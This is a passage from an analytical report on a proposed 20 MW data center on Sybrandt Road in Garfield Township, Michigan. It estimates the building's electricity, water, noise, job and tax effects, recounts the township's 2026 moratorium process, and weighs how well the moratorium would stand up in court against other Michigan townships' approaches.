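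Most of the published evidence comes from campuses of 100 MW or more. Cervenka's building would have drawn at most 20 MW, the spare capacity he reported at the Cass Road substation. Some of the evidence scales down easily, since a fifth of the servers need about a fifth of the cooling. But the effect on electric bills depends on the size of the utility, and the effect of noise depends on how close the neighbors live.

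### Electricity demand

If the building ran at 20 MW for all 8,760 hours of a year, it would use 175,200 MWh. Actual use would probably be lower, because servers are not always busy. *The Data Center Next Door* (2026), a University of Southern California guide for communities, assumes that AI chips work 70% of the time. If the whole building averaged 70% of its maximum, it would use about 122,600 MWh a year.

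An average Michigan home uses roughly 8 MWh a year, so 175,200 MWh would supply about 22,000 homes. An expert quoted by WKAR equated the 1,400 MW campus in Saline Township with 1.1 million homes. That ratio gives a lower figure of about 15,700 homes for 20 MW, but it implies that each home uses 11 MWh a year, which is high for Michigan.

The local utility's sales are a more useful comparison. Traverse City Light & Power's *Renewable Energy Annual Report* (2025) gives average retail sales of 320,545 MWh a year for 2021 to 2023. The data center would have used 55% as much electricity as all the utility's existing customers combined at full load, or 38% as much at the lower estimate.

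A utility also has to plan for its peak load, the highest demand at any one time. Traverse City Light & Power's *TCLP Report 2024-2025* (2026) lists a load factor of 54.55%, which means average demand was a little over half the peak. The sales figure works out to an average of 36.6 MW, so the peak was probably around 67 MW, or slightly higher if sales have grown since 2023. Another 20 MW would raise the peak by up to 30%.

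By comparison, the expert on WKAR put the Saline Township campus at 25% of the current load of DTE, the large Detroit utility that will serve it. Cervenka's project was one-seventieth the size of that campus, but it would have increased its own utility's load by a larger percentage. His distinction between small projects and hyperscale campuses therefore doesn't help his case much on electricity.

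Spare capacity at a substation means that its equipment can carry another 20 MW, but the utility still has to get the electricity. The utility's executive director, Brandie Ekren, presumably knew what it could buy when she said it had enough. The utility gets much of its power through contracts with the Michigan Public Power Agency, which buys for city-owned utilities. Traverse City Light & Power's *Financial Statements* (2025) list commitments to help pay for three power plants, along with contracts for solar, wind and landfill gas.

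The new demand would also have lowered the renewable share of the utility's electricity unless the utility bought more renewable power. In 2024 it used renewable energy credits, each representing one megawatt-hour, to cover 25% of its average sales. With the data center running at full load, the same credits would have covered 16%. Keeping the share at 25% would have required about 44,000 more credits a year.

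Extra demand can also matter when the regional grid is short of power. Traverse City Light & Power's *Understanding Grid Alerts & Reliability* explains that the grid operator, MISO, may then ask local utilities to cut back, with controlled outages as the last resort. A data center could help by delaying some of its computing or switching to its own backup supply, though diesel generators would expose neighbors to noise and exhaust.

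### Electricity bills

*A Question of Fit* (Kassir 2026), a Caltech report that draws on a June workshop, describes two ways a big new customer can raise other people's bills. The utility may have to build substations, lines or power plants and recover some of the cost from all its customers. The new demand can also make electricity more expensive to supply, for instance by forcing the utility to buy power when it is scarce.

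A big customer can lower bills too. A utility pays for its poles, wires and staff however much electricity it sells, so a new customer that uses existing equipment spreads those costs more widely. Data centers are fairly good customers in this respect because they run day and night. If Cervenka's building had drawn a steady 20 MW, the utility's load factor would have risen from about 55% to 65%, so its equipment would have sat idle less.

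In the 2025 fiscal year, the utility's industrial customers paid an average of 8.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the power cost the utility about 7.1 cents to supply. If the data center had paid the same price and its power had cost the same to supply, the difference would have contributed roughly $1.75 million a year toward the utility's other costs.

That is a substantial amount for this utility. In August 2026 it proposed a 5% rate increase for reasons unrelated to data centers, including reliability and rising equipment costs. *TCLP Rate Hike Looms* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that the increase would bring in more than $470,000 a year from residential customers and more than $1 million from commercial customers. The data center's contribution could have been about as large as the two combined.

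But the result depends heavily on what the extra power costs. *Rate Tariff Sheets* (2025) sets out how Traverse City Light & Power passes on the cost of purchased power. Each month, the utility divides its net spending on purchased power by the energy it supplied, compares that average with a base cost, and adjusts every customer's bill for the difference. Expensive power for one customer therefore raises the average for everybody, unless a special contract prevents it.

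Suppose the utility sold 350,000 MWh a year to its existing customers, roughly what its 2025 revenue implies, and paid 9 cents per kilowatt-hour for the data center's power. The average cost of power would rise by about 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour. A home using 8,000 kilowatt-hours a year would pay about $50 more, and existing customers together would pay about $2.2 million more, which is more than the $1.75 million. If the new power cost 6 cents, the same home would save about $30 a year.

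These calculations leave out new equipment and any special terms, so they can't predict what would have happened to bills. But they show that a difference of two or three cents in the price of power could have turned the project from a benefit into a burden. Kassir similarly finds no general rule in the research and recommends analyzing the particular utility.

The "customized agreement" that Ekren wanted could have settled much of this. It could have charged Cervenka the actual cost of his power, made him pay for any upgrades and set a minimum bill, since the utility might sign long contracts for power and then lose him as a customer. A year's power for the building would cost about $12.4 million at 7.1 cents. That is nearly as much as the utility's unrestricted net position, a rough measure of its financial cushion, which was $12.9 million in June 2025.

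Garfield Township would have had little say in such an agreement. Traverse City's commission appoints the utility's seven-member board, and nearly all the members must live in the city. The township could reject a building because of its effects on the neighborhood but could not set the price of the building's electricity.

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta agreed in January 2026 to protect residential customers from the cost of connecting their data centers to the grid, according to USC. Cervenka, a small developer with no announced tenant, had made no such promise.

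### Water and sewer

Nearly all the electricity a server uses becomes heat. In an evaporative system, water carries the heat to a cooling tower, where some of the water evaporates and cools the rest. This takes relatively little electricity but uses up water continuously. Minerals build up in the remaining water, so the operator has to drain some of it into a sewer and replace it.

In a closed loop without evaporation, fans can cool the liquid when the outside air is cold enough. In warmer weather, compressors cool it, as in a home air conditioner. Compressors use a lot of electricity, so saving water can mean using more power.

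The usual measure of water use is liters per kilowatt-hour of computing. USC gives 1.8 or more for data centers that cool with water, and calculates that a 100 MW site would use about 400 million gallons a year. At 1.8 liters, 20 MW of computing would use 83 million gallons a year, or about 228,000 a day. The daily figure falls to about 190,000 if the 20 MW also has to run the cooling and other equipment. An American household uses about 300 gallons a day, so an evaporative system at Sybrandt Road might have used as much water as 600 to 800 homes.

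So the water demand would have been far smaller than the electricity demand, relative to household use. It could still have been a problem on hot days, when cooling systems need the most water and people are watering their lawns. An annual total may not show this, and Kassir advises communities to look at peak use as well.

The best-known example of heavy water use comes from much larger sites, Google's data centers in The Dalles, Oregon. They used 434 million gallons in 2024, about 30% of the local utility's drinking water, according to the USC guide. The guide also says the centers draw 150 to 200 MW and use at least 1.9 liters of water per kilowatt-hour. At those rates they would have used well over 600 million gallons, so they probably ran below 150 MW on average. This is another reason to treat estimates based on full load as upper limits.

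If Cervenka's building used no water for cooling, as his application claimed, most of the concern about water would disappear. The site would not need a larger water line, and its few employees might use less water than many ordinary industrial businesses would in the same building.

The claim is plausible. Air can cool racks of ordinary servers that draw up to about 8 kilowatts each, according to USC, but AI racks draw 15 to 40 kilowatts and need liquid. If about 16.7 MW of the 20 MW went to computing, the building would need about 2,100 racks at 8 kilowatts or 420 at 40 kilowatts. It would be much easier to fit 420 racks into an existing building on 3.45 acres, so a tenant who wanted the full 20 MW might well have chosen liquid cooling, which could have used a closed loop.

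The extra electricity for compressors would not necessarily have increased the strain on the utility. If 20 MW was the limit, a less efficient cooling system would have left less power for the servers. *Data Centers* (2026), a list of questions for communities from North Dakota State University, defines the usual measure, power usage effectiveness, as a facility's total power divided by the power for its computing equipment. At a ratio of 1.2, a 20 MW building has 16.7 MW for computing, and at 1.4 it has 14.3 MW. A tenant would therefore lose computing capacity by giving up evaporative cooling, and might later want to change the cooling system.

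Cooling without evaporation also moves some of the water use to power plants, many of which use water for their own cooling. USC estimates that this can add 50% to a data center's water use. That water would come from wherever the power plants are, so it matters little for Garfield's water system, though it may matter to residents who object to the industry as a whole.

Garfield depends on Traverse City for water and sewer service, which Hannon described as an added complication. The township decides whether a data center may open, but the city's systems would have to supply its water and take its wastewater. A project that needed 200,000 gallons a day could use capacity that the city or the township wanted for new housing. Hot or salty wastewater could also be a problem for the city's treatment plant, even in fairly small volumes.

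The arrangement also gives some protection, because a later tenant at Sybrandt Road who wanted evaporative cooling would have to get the water from the city system, and a sudden increase of that size would be hard to hide. Garfield would have needed to consult the city before relying on this, since a small pipe or a contractual limit would restrain a tenant much better than a promise in a letter.

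### Noise

Hannon told the planning commissioners that noise was a bigger concern than the staff had "initially thought." He pointed to communities where neighbors had complained about a constant hum. Much of this noise comes from cooling fans, pumps, transformers and the compressors in liquid chillers. It continues at night, when other noise dies down, and tends to get worse in hot weather because the fans run faster.

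Backup generators are much louder but run less often. A large diesel generator commonly produces 2 or 3 MW, so a 20 MW building would need roughly seven to ten of them, plus any spares. If the operator tested ten generators separately for half an hour each month, the neighbors would hear about five hours of testing a month. Diesel exhaust also contains soot. In Grant County, Washington, where data centers draw 500 to 700 MW in total, the state studied the health risks and limited the testing. Cervenka's building would have had far fewer generators, but people could still have been close to their exhaust.

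Sound from a small source drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. Decibels are logarithmic, so ten identical machines together are only 10 decibels louder than one, which most people hear as about twice as loud. The table shows the resulting sound levels for cooling units that each produce 75 decibels at 25 feet. That figure is an assumption because Cervenka had not submitted any equipment details.

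| Distance | One unit | Ten units | Ten units behind a barrier that blocks 10 decibels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 feet | 63 | 73 | 63 |
| 200 feet | 57 | 67 | 57 |
| 400 feet | 51 | 61 | 51 |
| 800 feet | 45 | 55 | 45 |

If the 3.45-acre site were square, each side would be about 390 feet long. Machinery in the middle would be less than 200 feet from the nearest property line, and machinery at the minimum side setback would be 15 feet from the line. A larger campus can put several hundred feet of empty land around its equipment. Cervenka would have had to rely instead on quieter machines, barriers and the background noise of an industrial area.

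Barriers block the low-frequency hum of fans and transformers less well than higher sounds. The usual decibel scale also gives little weight to low frequencies, so a building could pass a simple noise test and still annoy people in their bedrooms. Without engineering plans, nobody could check whether the sound screening Cervenka promised would be good enough.

Milligan does not name the communities Hannon had in mind. The most prominent Michigan case closely matches the description. It is in Dowagiac, a city of fewer than 6,000 people in the southwest of the state, where Alliance Cloud Services runs a data center. The parent company's name, Hyperscale Data, is not evidence that the site is a hyperscale data center.

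Marjorie and Billy Finn live across the street from the Dowagiac data center. Marjorie Finn told MLive that it was "like we're living in a prison in our own yard," according to the Daily Dot. Another resident, Lindy Valenzuela, said that in hot weather the fans gave her family headaches after a few minutes outside, according to WXYZ's *Neighbors say noise from Michigan data center is 24/7*. Valenzuela's toddler sleeps on the side of the house that faces the site.

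Valenzuela is a plaintiff in a class action that a Detroit law firm filed in federal court on May 26, 2026, on behalf of people living within a mile of the data center. The complaint alleges that the noise comes through closed windows, according to News From The States' *Federal class action lawsuit filed over Dowagiac data center noise*. These are accusations in a lawsuit, and the noise may be much worse for people across the street than for those a mile away.

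The city's measurements are stronger evidence. Dowagiac adopted an industrial noise ordinance with limits of 65 decibels by day and 55 at night, then fined the data center for exceeding them, according to Tom's Hardware's *It sounds like someone set up a vacuum*. The company disputes the city's readings and method. By the table's arithmetic, the noise from ten unscreened cooling units would fall to Dowagiac's night limit at about 800 feet. Meeting that limit at 200 feet would require a reduction of 12 decibels.

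Dowagiac is a reasonable comparison in size, although its equipment may be quite different. According to BroBible, Hyperscale Data said it was in advanced talks on a deal for 20 MW of AI computing at its Michigan campus, and 20 MW is also the most that Cervenka's building could have drawn. The company's chief executive told residents the site was moving from cryptocurrency to AI. Cryptocurrency mines often use cheap, loud fans, so some of the noise might stop when the mining machines are removed.

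The bitcoin mine in Dafter Township that led nearby Clark Township to adopt a moratorium was even smaller. It consisted of three data centers in shipping containers, across the street from a school that put its expansion on hold, according to Michigan Public's *Bitcoin mining farm in eastern UP prompts school to pause expansion* (2025). The case shows that even a tiny data center can disturb people across the road, but not that Cervenka's project would have been as bad, because containers block less noise than a solid building does.

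USC is more optimistic. Its guide states that surprisingly few data centers have caused noise disputes and that the disputes have not lasted. But it also reports continuing arguments over noise rules in Prince William County, Virginia. The guide cites a study of neighboring Loudoun County that found, if anything, slightly higher property values closer to data centers. Loudoun has more data centers than anywhere else in the country, and many other things push up its land prices, so the result is weak evidence about home values near Cass Road.

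Noise was probably the strongest objection to this building. The developer had an answer on water, and the utility could write a contract for electricity, but the small site made noise hard to avoid. The problem might still have been solvable, because good equipment inside a solid building, well away from homes, can be fairly quiet.

### Jobs and taxes

A data center employs few people once it is running. USC's rule of thumb is 0.5 to 1 permanent job per megawatt, or 10 to 20 jobs at 20 MW. The rule comes from sites of around 100 MW and may be too low for a small one, because some positions are needed whatever the site's size. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes at least four full-time employees, so two such positions would account for eight or nine jobs.

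Harbor Farmz, the cannabis company in Kalamazoo, had about 30 employees in a building that drew 1 MW. Cervenka's data center might have employed half as many people and drawn up to twenty times as much power. His promise of "very limited traffic" was probably accurate, partly because few people would have worked there.

Construction would have temporarily provided more work. USC estimates 5 to 8 construction jobs per megawatt over 18 to 36 months, or 100 to 160 jobs for a 20 MW project. Reusing a building might not have reduced this much, since the shell makes up only about 10% of the cost of a typical large data center and the busiest period comes when workers install electrical and cooling equipment. Many of those workers could have come from outside the Traverse City area.

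The effect on the wider economy is less certain. USC reports growing evidence that places with data centers do not see a general rise in income or economic output per person, and attributes this to the small number of permanent jobs. Kassir agrees that data centers provide little employment but argues that they can be good sources of tax revenue if local taxes apply to their equipment.

Michigan taxes business equipment, including computers, as well as land and buildings. Taxable value starts at half of market value, and a mill is a tax of $1 per $1,000 of taxable value. Equipment worth $100 million would therefore bring in $50,000 a year for each mill. The township would receive only part of the total, because schools, the county and other bodies levy their own mills on the same property.

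The value of the equipment the building would have held is hard to estimate. USC puts the upper-end cost of a data center at about $20 million per megawatt, but its $4 billion total for a 100 MW site works out to $40 million per megawatt. A 20 MW building full of AI chips might therefore have cost $400 million to $800 million, with computing equipment making up about 65%. Ordinary business servers would have cost much less. Computers also lose value quickly, so tax revenue would have fallen after the first year or two unless the tenant kept replacing them. USC expects AI chips to be replaced every three to six years.

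On these figures, the project could have paid far more in property tax than an ordinary warehouse, even if it did not employ many people. Hannon's concern about exaggerated benefits therefore applies better to jobs than to taxes. State sales tax might also have added to public revenue, since a building with 10 to 20 employees would fall short of the 30 jobs Michigan requires for its 2024 exemption. That money would have gone to the state, however, and no company had committed to buying servers.

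Traverse City could have gained too. Its utility pays the city a fee of about 5% of revenue. At the average industrial price, a 20 MW customer would spend around $14 million a year on electricity, so the city would have received roughly $700,000 a year. Garfield's residents would have lived beside the building and its generators, but the fee would have gone to Traverse City.

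## July and August 2026: creating and using the moratorium power

Garfield Township's board halted data centers in two steps. It first amended the zoning ordinance to add a general procedure for moratoriums, then used that procedure to impose one on data centers and cryptocurrency mining. The planning commission held its hearing on the amendment on July 8 and discussed a data center moratorium on July 22, before the board had voted on the amendment.

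### The July 8 hearing

More than 100 people came to the planning commission's meeting on July 8, and public comment lasted nearly two hours, La reported. Milligan put it at 90 minutes. One of them may have left out comments on other subjects. If speakers took three minutes each, a common limit at local meetings, 30 to 40 people would have spoken, so most of the crowd probably only listened.

The amendment would let the township pause other land uses as well as data centers, and Commissioner Cara Eule said that writing it meant imagining "the things we don't know in the future." The speakers still concentrated on data centers. According to La, every comment about the moratorium opposed data centers, with objections to their environmental impact, energy use and economic value. Milligan wrote that the "vast majority" of comments were against data centers, so a few speakers may have been neutral,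 in favor or talking about something else.

Nancy Smith of Traverse City told the commissioners that people who grow up near fresh water "don't take it for granted" and that the region's water needs protection. Cervenka has promised to use no water for cooling, which addresses part of this objection but may not satisfy someone who thinks the region should not take the risk.

Some speakers wanted a permanent ban. Shannon DeBruyn, from nearby Peninsula Township, accepted that keeping data centers out of one township would not make AI go away, but called it "one voice that we can have." DeBruyn asked officials to adopt the moratorium and look for ways to ban data centers entirely. Michigan law restricts total bans on a land use, so the township could not simply prohibit them.

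Township officials supported the moratorium because they wanted time to write rules under which some data centers could open, while DeBruyn supported it but wanted none to open. This disagreement mattered little in July, but it could easily resurface once the township has draft rules that would allow a data center on a particular street.

Eule was pleased that people of different politics agreed, which she called "rare in this day and age." Asa Woodruff, a Traverse City resident, told La that the issue could unite people from "different ends of the spectrum."

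The crowd was not a representative sample of the township. A hundred people is about half a percent of its population, and La noted that Cervenka's plan had attracted attention on social media before the meeting. Some of the audience lived outside the township. Of the three members of the public whom La quoted, one was from Peninsula Township and two were from Traverse City, although many Garfield residents have Traverse City mailing addresses. The statewide polls in September suggest that the crowd held the majority view, but they also found a sizable minority who did not oppose data centers.

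The reports of the hearing don't name anyone in that minority. The only named advocate for a data center in Garfield that summer was Cervenka, who had a financial interest in one. Others might have gained from his project, such as electricity customers if the power contract had turned out well, but each would have gained too little to make an evening at a public meeting worthwhile.

### What the enabling amendment allows

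The planning commission recommended the amendment to the township board that night. Under the procedure, the township can impose a moratorium on a land use that might "adversely affect the health, safety, or welfare" of residents or damage property. A moratorium is meant to give officials time to update the zoning ordinance, the master plan or both.

Deputy Planning Director Stephen Hannon explained the steps to the commissioners on July 22. The planning commission recommends a moratorium to the township board and explains why the township needs it, and the board then decides. A moratorium can last up to a year, and the board can extend it by six months if it needs more time.

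The test for imposing a moratorium is easy to meet because almost any land use, including a gas station or an apartment building with too little parking, could harm somebody's health or property. Milligan says the procedure is meant for "emerging" land uses, but a future board might stretch that word to cover an unpopular project of a familiar kind.

The time limit and the required reasons are probably better safeguards than the test. A board that wanted to block apartments would need the planning commission to explain what was wrong with the existing rules, and it could block the apartments for at most 18 months. A delay that long could still end a project whose financing had a deadline.

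Planning Director John Sych told the July 8 meeting that Michigan's zoning law does not mention moratoriums. He thought putting them in the zoning ordinance would make them stronger than the standalone ordinances and resolutions other townships had used. "We want to ensure that we have not just a quick reaction," he said.

Some townships have written moratoriums into their zoning in fewer steps. In Allegan County, Wayland Township's draft *Zoning Ordinance Amendment to Enact a Temporary Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) would add the data center moratorium to the ordinance as a new subsection. This would take one amendment, whereas Garfield needed an amendment and a further vote. However, Wayland would need another amendment to pause a different land use, which Garfield could do with its existing procedure.

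The board of Eagle Township, in Clinton County, took both of Garfield's steps in one evening. At a February 17 meeting attended by six citizens, it passed a resolution to allow moratoriums in the township's zoning and then a second to impose a moratorium on data centers, according to the meeting synopsis from Eagle Township (2026).

In Garfield, 48 days passed between the July 8 hearing and the final vote. The slower process gave more than 100 people a chance to comment, but any developer with complete plans could also have used that time to apply under the old rules.

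### When the board adopted the amendment

Milligan reported in July that the board had scheduled its own public hearing on the amendment for August 11 and could vote that night. Two weeks before that report, Sych had told La that a vote was likely at the end of August. On August 26, Milligan wrote that trustees had "recently approved" the new rules but did not give a date.

Trustees most likely adopted the amendment on August 11. That was 34 days after the planning commission recommended it, which left enough time for the county's thirty-day review. Under the Michigan Zoning Enabling Act, an amendment normally takes effect seven days after the township publishes notice of its adoption, so one adopted on August 25 would not yet have been in force when trustees voted on the data center moratorium that evening.

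Even with a vote on August 11, the township would have had to publish the notice by about August 17 for the procedure to be in force on August 25. That was feasible but left little time.

### The planning commission's reasons

The July 22 discussion covered Hannon's list of possible harms and the gaps in the township's rules. When the commission later recommended the moratorium, it mainly wanted the township to address the gaps, such as approval by right and the single definition for data centers of every size. A staff memo said the township might need to split that definition into several.

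These were sensible reasons for a pause. The ordinance had no decibel limit, and staff could approve a very large building without a hearing. Those gaps were clear without proof that a data center would be noisy, so the commission could support a moratorium without settling the disputes about electric bills and jobs.

Why the township needed a whole year is less clear. Sych said in February that a special use permit requirement and some standards for data centers would not be hard to put together. The enabling amendment took about seven weeks from its first hearing to its first use. If the data center rules take as long to go through hearings, officials will have more than ten months to study the subject and write a draft.

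But since February the work had grown to include new definitions, a decision on which districts should allow data centers, and possible standards for noise, cooling, water and electricity. Garfield's recent experience with food trucks also suggests that a year is reasonable. Trustees approved zoning and licensing rules for food trucks on June 23, after discussing the idea since the previous fall, Milligan reported. Data centers raise harder technical questions, so rules for them could easily take as long.

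### The August 25 vote

The trustees had received many emails and comments about data centers before they met on August 25. Before the vote, Supervisor Joe McManus said the township had wanted to follow a proper process rather than issue a moratorium "haphazardly." He claimed that other municipalities were losing in court because they had adopted "knee-jerk moratoriums" without such a process. He also told the audience that Garfield could not ban data centers outright.

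The board then approved the moratorium unanimously. McManus said residents had turned out "in great numbers" and had shown that the township was on the right path. He also spoke of "universal acceptance and support of the public," according to Interlochen Public Radio. That was a fair description of the people who came to the July hearing but an exaggeration overall, since Cervenka had asked the trustees in June to treat small projects differently.

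### One year, with a possible extension

On August 25 the board adopted a one-year moratorium and left a six-month extension for later. Reports mention both one year and 18 months because 18 months was always the maximum, including the extension. The Ticker's July article, for example, said that a moratorium would give officials "up to 18 months" to update the zoning.

To extend the moratorium, the board would have to decide that it needed more time, probably in the summer of 2027. Michigan elects its township boards in presidential election years, so unless somebody leaves early, the trustees who imposed the moratorium will also decide whether to extend it.

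The exact end date depends on when the moratorium took effect, which neither The Ticker nor Interlochen Public Radio reported. If it took effect on the night of the vote, it will last until August 25, 2027, or until February 25, 2028, with the full extension.

The moratorium may have started a little later. Wayland Township's draft would take effect eight days after publication, and the Zoning Enabling Act gives a township fifteen days to publish notice of a zoning amendment. If Garfield followed the same timetable and used all fifteen days, the moratorium began around September 17, 2026. It would then run to mid-September 2027, or to mid-March 2028 with the extension.

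The earlier dates are somewhat more likely. The data center vote probably came only two weeks after the vote on the enabling amendment, which would be very quick for another full zoning amendment with its own county review. The new procedure therefore seems to let the board impose a moratorium more directly. The board could presumably also lift the moratorium before the year is over if the township finishes its new rules.

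### What the moratorium stops

The moratorium stops the township from processing or approving applications for data centers and cryptocurrency mining facilities. A complete application for a land use permit counts as approved if the zoning administrator misses the deadline, so if the township had only stopped issuing approvals, an applicant might have argued that the deadline was still running.

Although the July discussions were about data centers, the board's moratorium also names cryptocurrency mining. The ordinance's broad definition probably covered mines already, but naming them prevents an operator from arguing that a mine is not a "data center" in the ordinary sense. The noise dispute over the bitcoin mine in Dafter Township was a practical reason to make sure mines were covered.

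Neither news outlet reported an exemption for small projects. Server closets should be unaffected, because they are accessory uses. A hospital or bank that wants a separate building for its servers would probably have to wait, even if the building drew less than 1 MW. The moratorium is therefore fairly strict on the kind of data center that Michigan organizations have run for years without much trouble. Its practical effect is hard to estimate, because the reports mention only Cervenka's project.

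While Cervenka's application is on hold, the township will not review his site plan, but he can presumably still talk to Traverse City Light & Power about a contract, pay for engineering work and comment on the draft rules. When the moratorium ends, the township will probably expect him to meet whatever rules it has adopted. If those rules require a special use permit, he will also need a public hearing, so a data center on Sybrandt Road is very unlikely to open before 2028.

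The moratorium does not affect other industrial uses, so a manufacturer or a warehouse business could still move into the building in the meantime under the ordinary rules.

Existing data centers should be able to keep operating, because a moratorium on applications does not close a business already operating lawfully, and zoning changes in Michigan generally leave such businesses in place. Traverse City Area Public Schools can therefore keep running its servers at the Sabin Data Center and replace them when they wear out. It is less clear whether an owner could expand. A new server hall would need a site plan, which the township would probably refuse to process. Replacing old servers with more powerful ones in the same room might not need zoning approval, even if it greatly increased electricity use.

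The moratorium also has no effect outside Garfield. A developer who does not want to wait could look at industrial land in Traverse City or neighboring East Bay Township. East Bay's planner said in February that an applicant might be able to argue for a data center there under the existing rules.

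## Whether the moratorium would survive a lawsuit

Garfield's moratorium would probably survive a lawsuit, at least for its first year. Supervisor Joe McManus said on August 25 that the township had set up a procedure first so that the moratorium could withstand a legal challenge, Milligan reported. The procedure puts Garfield in a better position than townships that acted by a quick resolution, but it leaves a gap that a developer's lawyer could use.

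### Where a township gets the power

Michigan townships have only the zoning power the Legislature gives them, and the Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Zoning Enabling Act* (2006) does not mention moratoriums. Its closest provision, a section on interim zoning, applies while a local government is preparing its "initial zoning ordinance," so it does not help Garfield, which already has one. A developer could use the section against the township by arguing that legislators knew how to authorize temporary zoning and did so only for places without any zoning.

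Michigan's courts have nevertheless let several moratoriums stand, including a brief halt on sewer connections in Harrison Township, according to Michigan State University Extension's *A zoning moratorium should only be done with caution*. Under the state constitution, courts must also read townships' powers liberally and include those that the law fairly implies. The most likely source of an implied power is the Act's general permission to regulate land development for public health, safety and welfare, though the Extension paper describes this authority as only "inferred."

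A township cannot give itself a zoning power that the state has withheld, so if Michigan law did not allow moratoriums, Garfield's enabling amendment would be as invalid as any moratorium based on it. If the law does allow them, the amendment supplies the procedure that the state left out. Michigan State University Extension suggests such an amendment as a possible "best practice," so Garfield was following mainstream advice.

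### How Ellington Township lost

The most useful case on procedure is about wind turbines. In 2016 a subsidiary of the energy company NextEra applied for a permit to build 19 turbines in Ellington Township, in Michigan's Thumb region, and put $65,000 in escrow to pay for the township's review. That November, voters replaced four of the five board members. The new board soon passed a resolution that halted wind applications for twelve months, and the company sued.

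In March 2018, in *Tuscola Wind III, LLC v. Ellington Township et al*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan declared Ellington Township's wind moratorium void. The township had argued that it was only pausing permits and had not changed its zoning. Judge Thomas Ludington disagreed because the moratorium removed the township's obligation to consider wind applications. A halt on a land use is therefore zoning, even if it is temporary, and a township must follow the Zoning Enabling Act's procedure to adopt one.

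Ludington added that the moratorium would have failed even if it had not counted as zoning. Under a doctrine called legislative equivalency, a Michigan township can suspend an ordinance only by an act of "equal dignity," which means another ordinance. A resolution is a less formal act that a board can usually pass in one evening.

In *Dan & Jan Clark, LLC v. Charter Township of Orion* (2009), however, the Michigan Court of Appeals upheld a moratorium that a township had adopted by resolution. Ludington gave several reasons not to follow that decision. It was unpublished, so it does not bind other courts, and the Orion moratorium lasted only 300 days with its extension and let landowners ask for a waiver. But a federal judge's reading of Michigan law does not bind the state's courts either, so a moratorium adopted by plain resolution is risky but not certain to fail.

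The Ellington ruling matters more for Garfield than for many other townships because Garfield's zoning ordinance expressly allowed data centers by right in two districts, and the moratorium suspended that right. Marengo Township, in Calhoun County, could more easily argue that its moratorium suspended nothing, because its zoning did not address data centers at all. That gap was one reason it adopted the moratorium, according to the township's *Ordinance Establishing Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

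### Four ways to write a moratorium

Michigan townships used several legal forms for their data center moratoriums in 2026. The simplest was a board resolution, such as Silver Creek Township's *Resolution No. 2026-003 Data Center Moratorium* (2026), from Cass County. It states that the zoning ordinance lacks adequate standards for emerging uses such as data centers, short-term rentals and solar energy. Those reasons would not protect the moratorium if a judge agreed with Ludington that the board had used the wrong legal form.

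Almira Township, in neighboring Benzie County, passed a standalone ordinance at a special meeting on January 28. Almira Township's *Ordinance #26-01 of 2026* (2026) halts applications for six months and allows two three-month extensions. Its findings are unusually specific. Residents depend entirely on groundwater, and the board found that a hyperscale data center could use up to five million gallons a day, as much water as nearly thirteen times the township's population would use. The ordinance also covers "regular scale" data centers, but the findings include much less about them.

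Almira's moratorium is an ordinance, and an ordinance can suspend another ordinance, so it avoids the equal dignity problem. But the township may not have followed the procedure for zoning amendments. The Michigan Townships Association's *Charter Ordinance Checklists* (2022) give separate steps for zoning amendments and for other ordinances, and a zoning amendment needs a planning commission hearing. Almira's board directed its planning commission to start work on data centers after the moratorium was in place, which suggests the commission had not held a hearing on the moratorium.

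Fruitland Township put its moratorium into its zoning ordinance as a new article. This is the safest form if the township follows the usual steps for an amendment. But the *Data Center Moratirum* [sic] *Ordinance* also lets the board extend the six-month halt by resolution, with no stated limit. A developer could reasonably challenge a long extension.

The closest match to Garfield's method is in Cooper Charter Township, near Kalamazoo. Its *Ordinance No. 283* (2026) amended the zoning ordinance to let the board impose a moratorium by resolution for up to twelve months and extend it by up to six. The resolution must include findings, and the township must publish a notice within fifteen days. Much of the ordinance's wording is the same as Garfield's, so the two townships may have worked from a common model. Cooper's board can act on its own judgment, whereas Garfield's planning commission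 makes a recommendation first.

Cooper then used the procedure to halt data centers. Cooper Charter Township's *Notice of Adoption* (2026) gives the length as "six (12) months," an error that could cause a dispute after six months over whether the moratorium has expired. Lima Township's *Notice of Public Hearing 7/27/2026* (2026) proposed a similar amendment in Washtenaw County.

| Legal form | Example | Does an ordinance authorize the halt? | Does the halt itself go through the zoning procedure? |
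|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | Silver Creek Township | No | No |
| Standalone ordinance | Almira Township | Yes | Probably not |
| Zoning amendment | Fruitland Township | Yes | Yes, if the township follows the usual steps |
| Enabling amendment, then a resolution | Cooper Charter Township | Yes | No, only the enabling amendment does |

### The gap in Garfield's procedure

Garfield gave notice of its enabling amendment and scheduled hearings before both the planning commission and the board. The commission then gave its reasons for a pause on data centers, and the board voted in public. A judge deciding whether officials had acted carefully would have a much fuller record to review than in a case like Ellington's.

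The August 25 vote leaves the moratorium open to a procedural challenge. News reports do not specify whether the board passed a resolution or an ordinance, but the timing suggests a resolution like Cooper's. If every temporary halt is a zoning change, as Ludington held, a developer could argue that each one needs its own hearing and county review. On this view, Garfield's enabling amendment would be an attempt to exempt the board from steps that state law requires.

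The township would answer that the zoning ordinance now provides for moratoriums, so the board did not suspend the ordinance by resolution. The planning commission does something similar when it grants a special use permit under standards in the ordinance. This is a decent argument, although a permit affects one property and the moratorium stops every data center in the township. The Ellington case did not test it, because that township had no enabling amendment.

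Planning Director John Sych was right when he said in July that Garfield's method is stronger than a plain resolution. It is less clear whether it is stronger than a standalone ordinance, because the township's general procedure for moratoriums went through zoning hearings but its data center moratorium probably did not.

Garfield could have avoided this problem by halting data centers directly through a zoning amendment, as Fruitland did. The amendment could have gone to the same July 8 hearing and taken effect at about the same time. The township would have given up a procedure that it can reuse for other land uses, but the data center moratorium would have been harder to challenge. If a court struck the moratorium down on this ground, the board could readopt it as a zoning amendment. That would take about seven weeks, during which a developer with complete plans could apply.

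The moratorium's breadth is another risk. *Local Government Considerations in Hyperscale Data Center Development* (Citizens Research Council of Michigan, 2026) says a halt on all data centers "may not withstand legal challenges." *Michigan's Data Center Moment* (National Law Review, 2026), by Varnum, a law firm that advises developers, also describes broad moratoriums as more vulnerable. Garfield has a reasonable defense, because its ordinance used one definition for data centers of every size and had no decibel limit for any of them. The township would have more trouble justifying a one-year wait for a bank's 0.1 MW server building.

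### Exclusionary zoning

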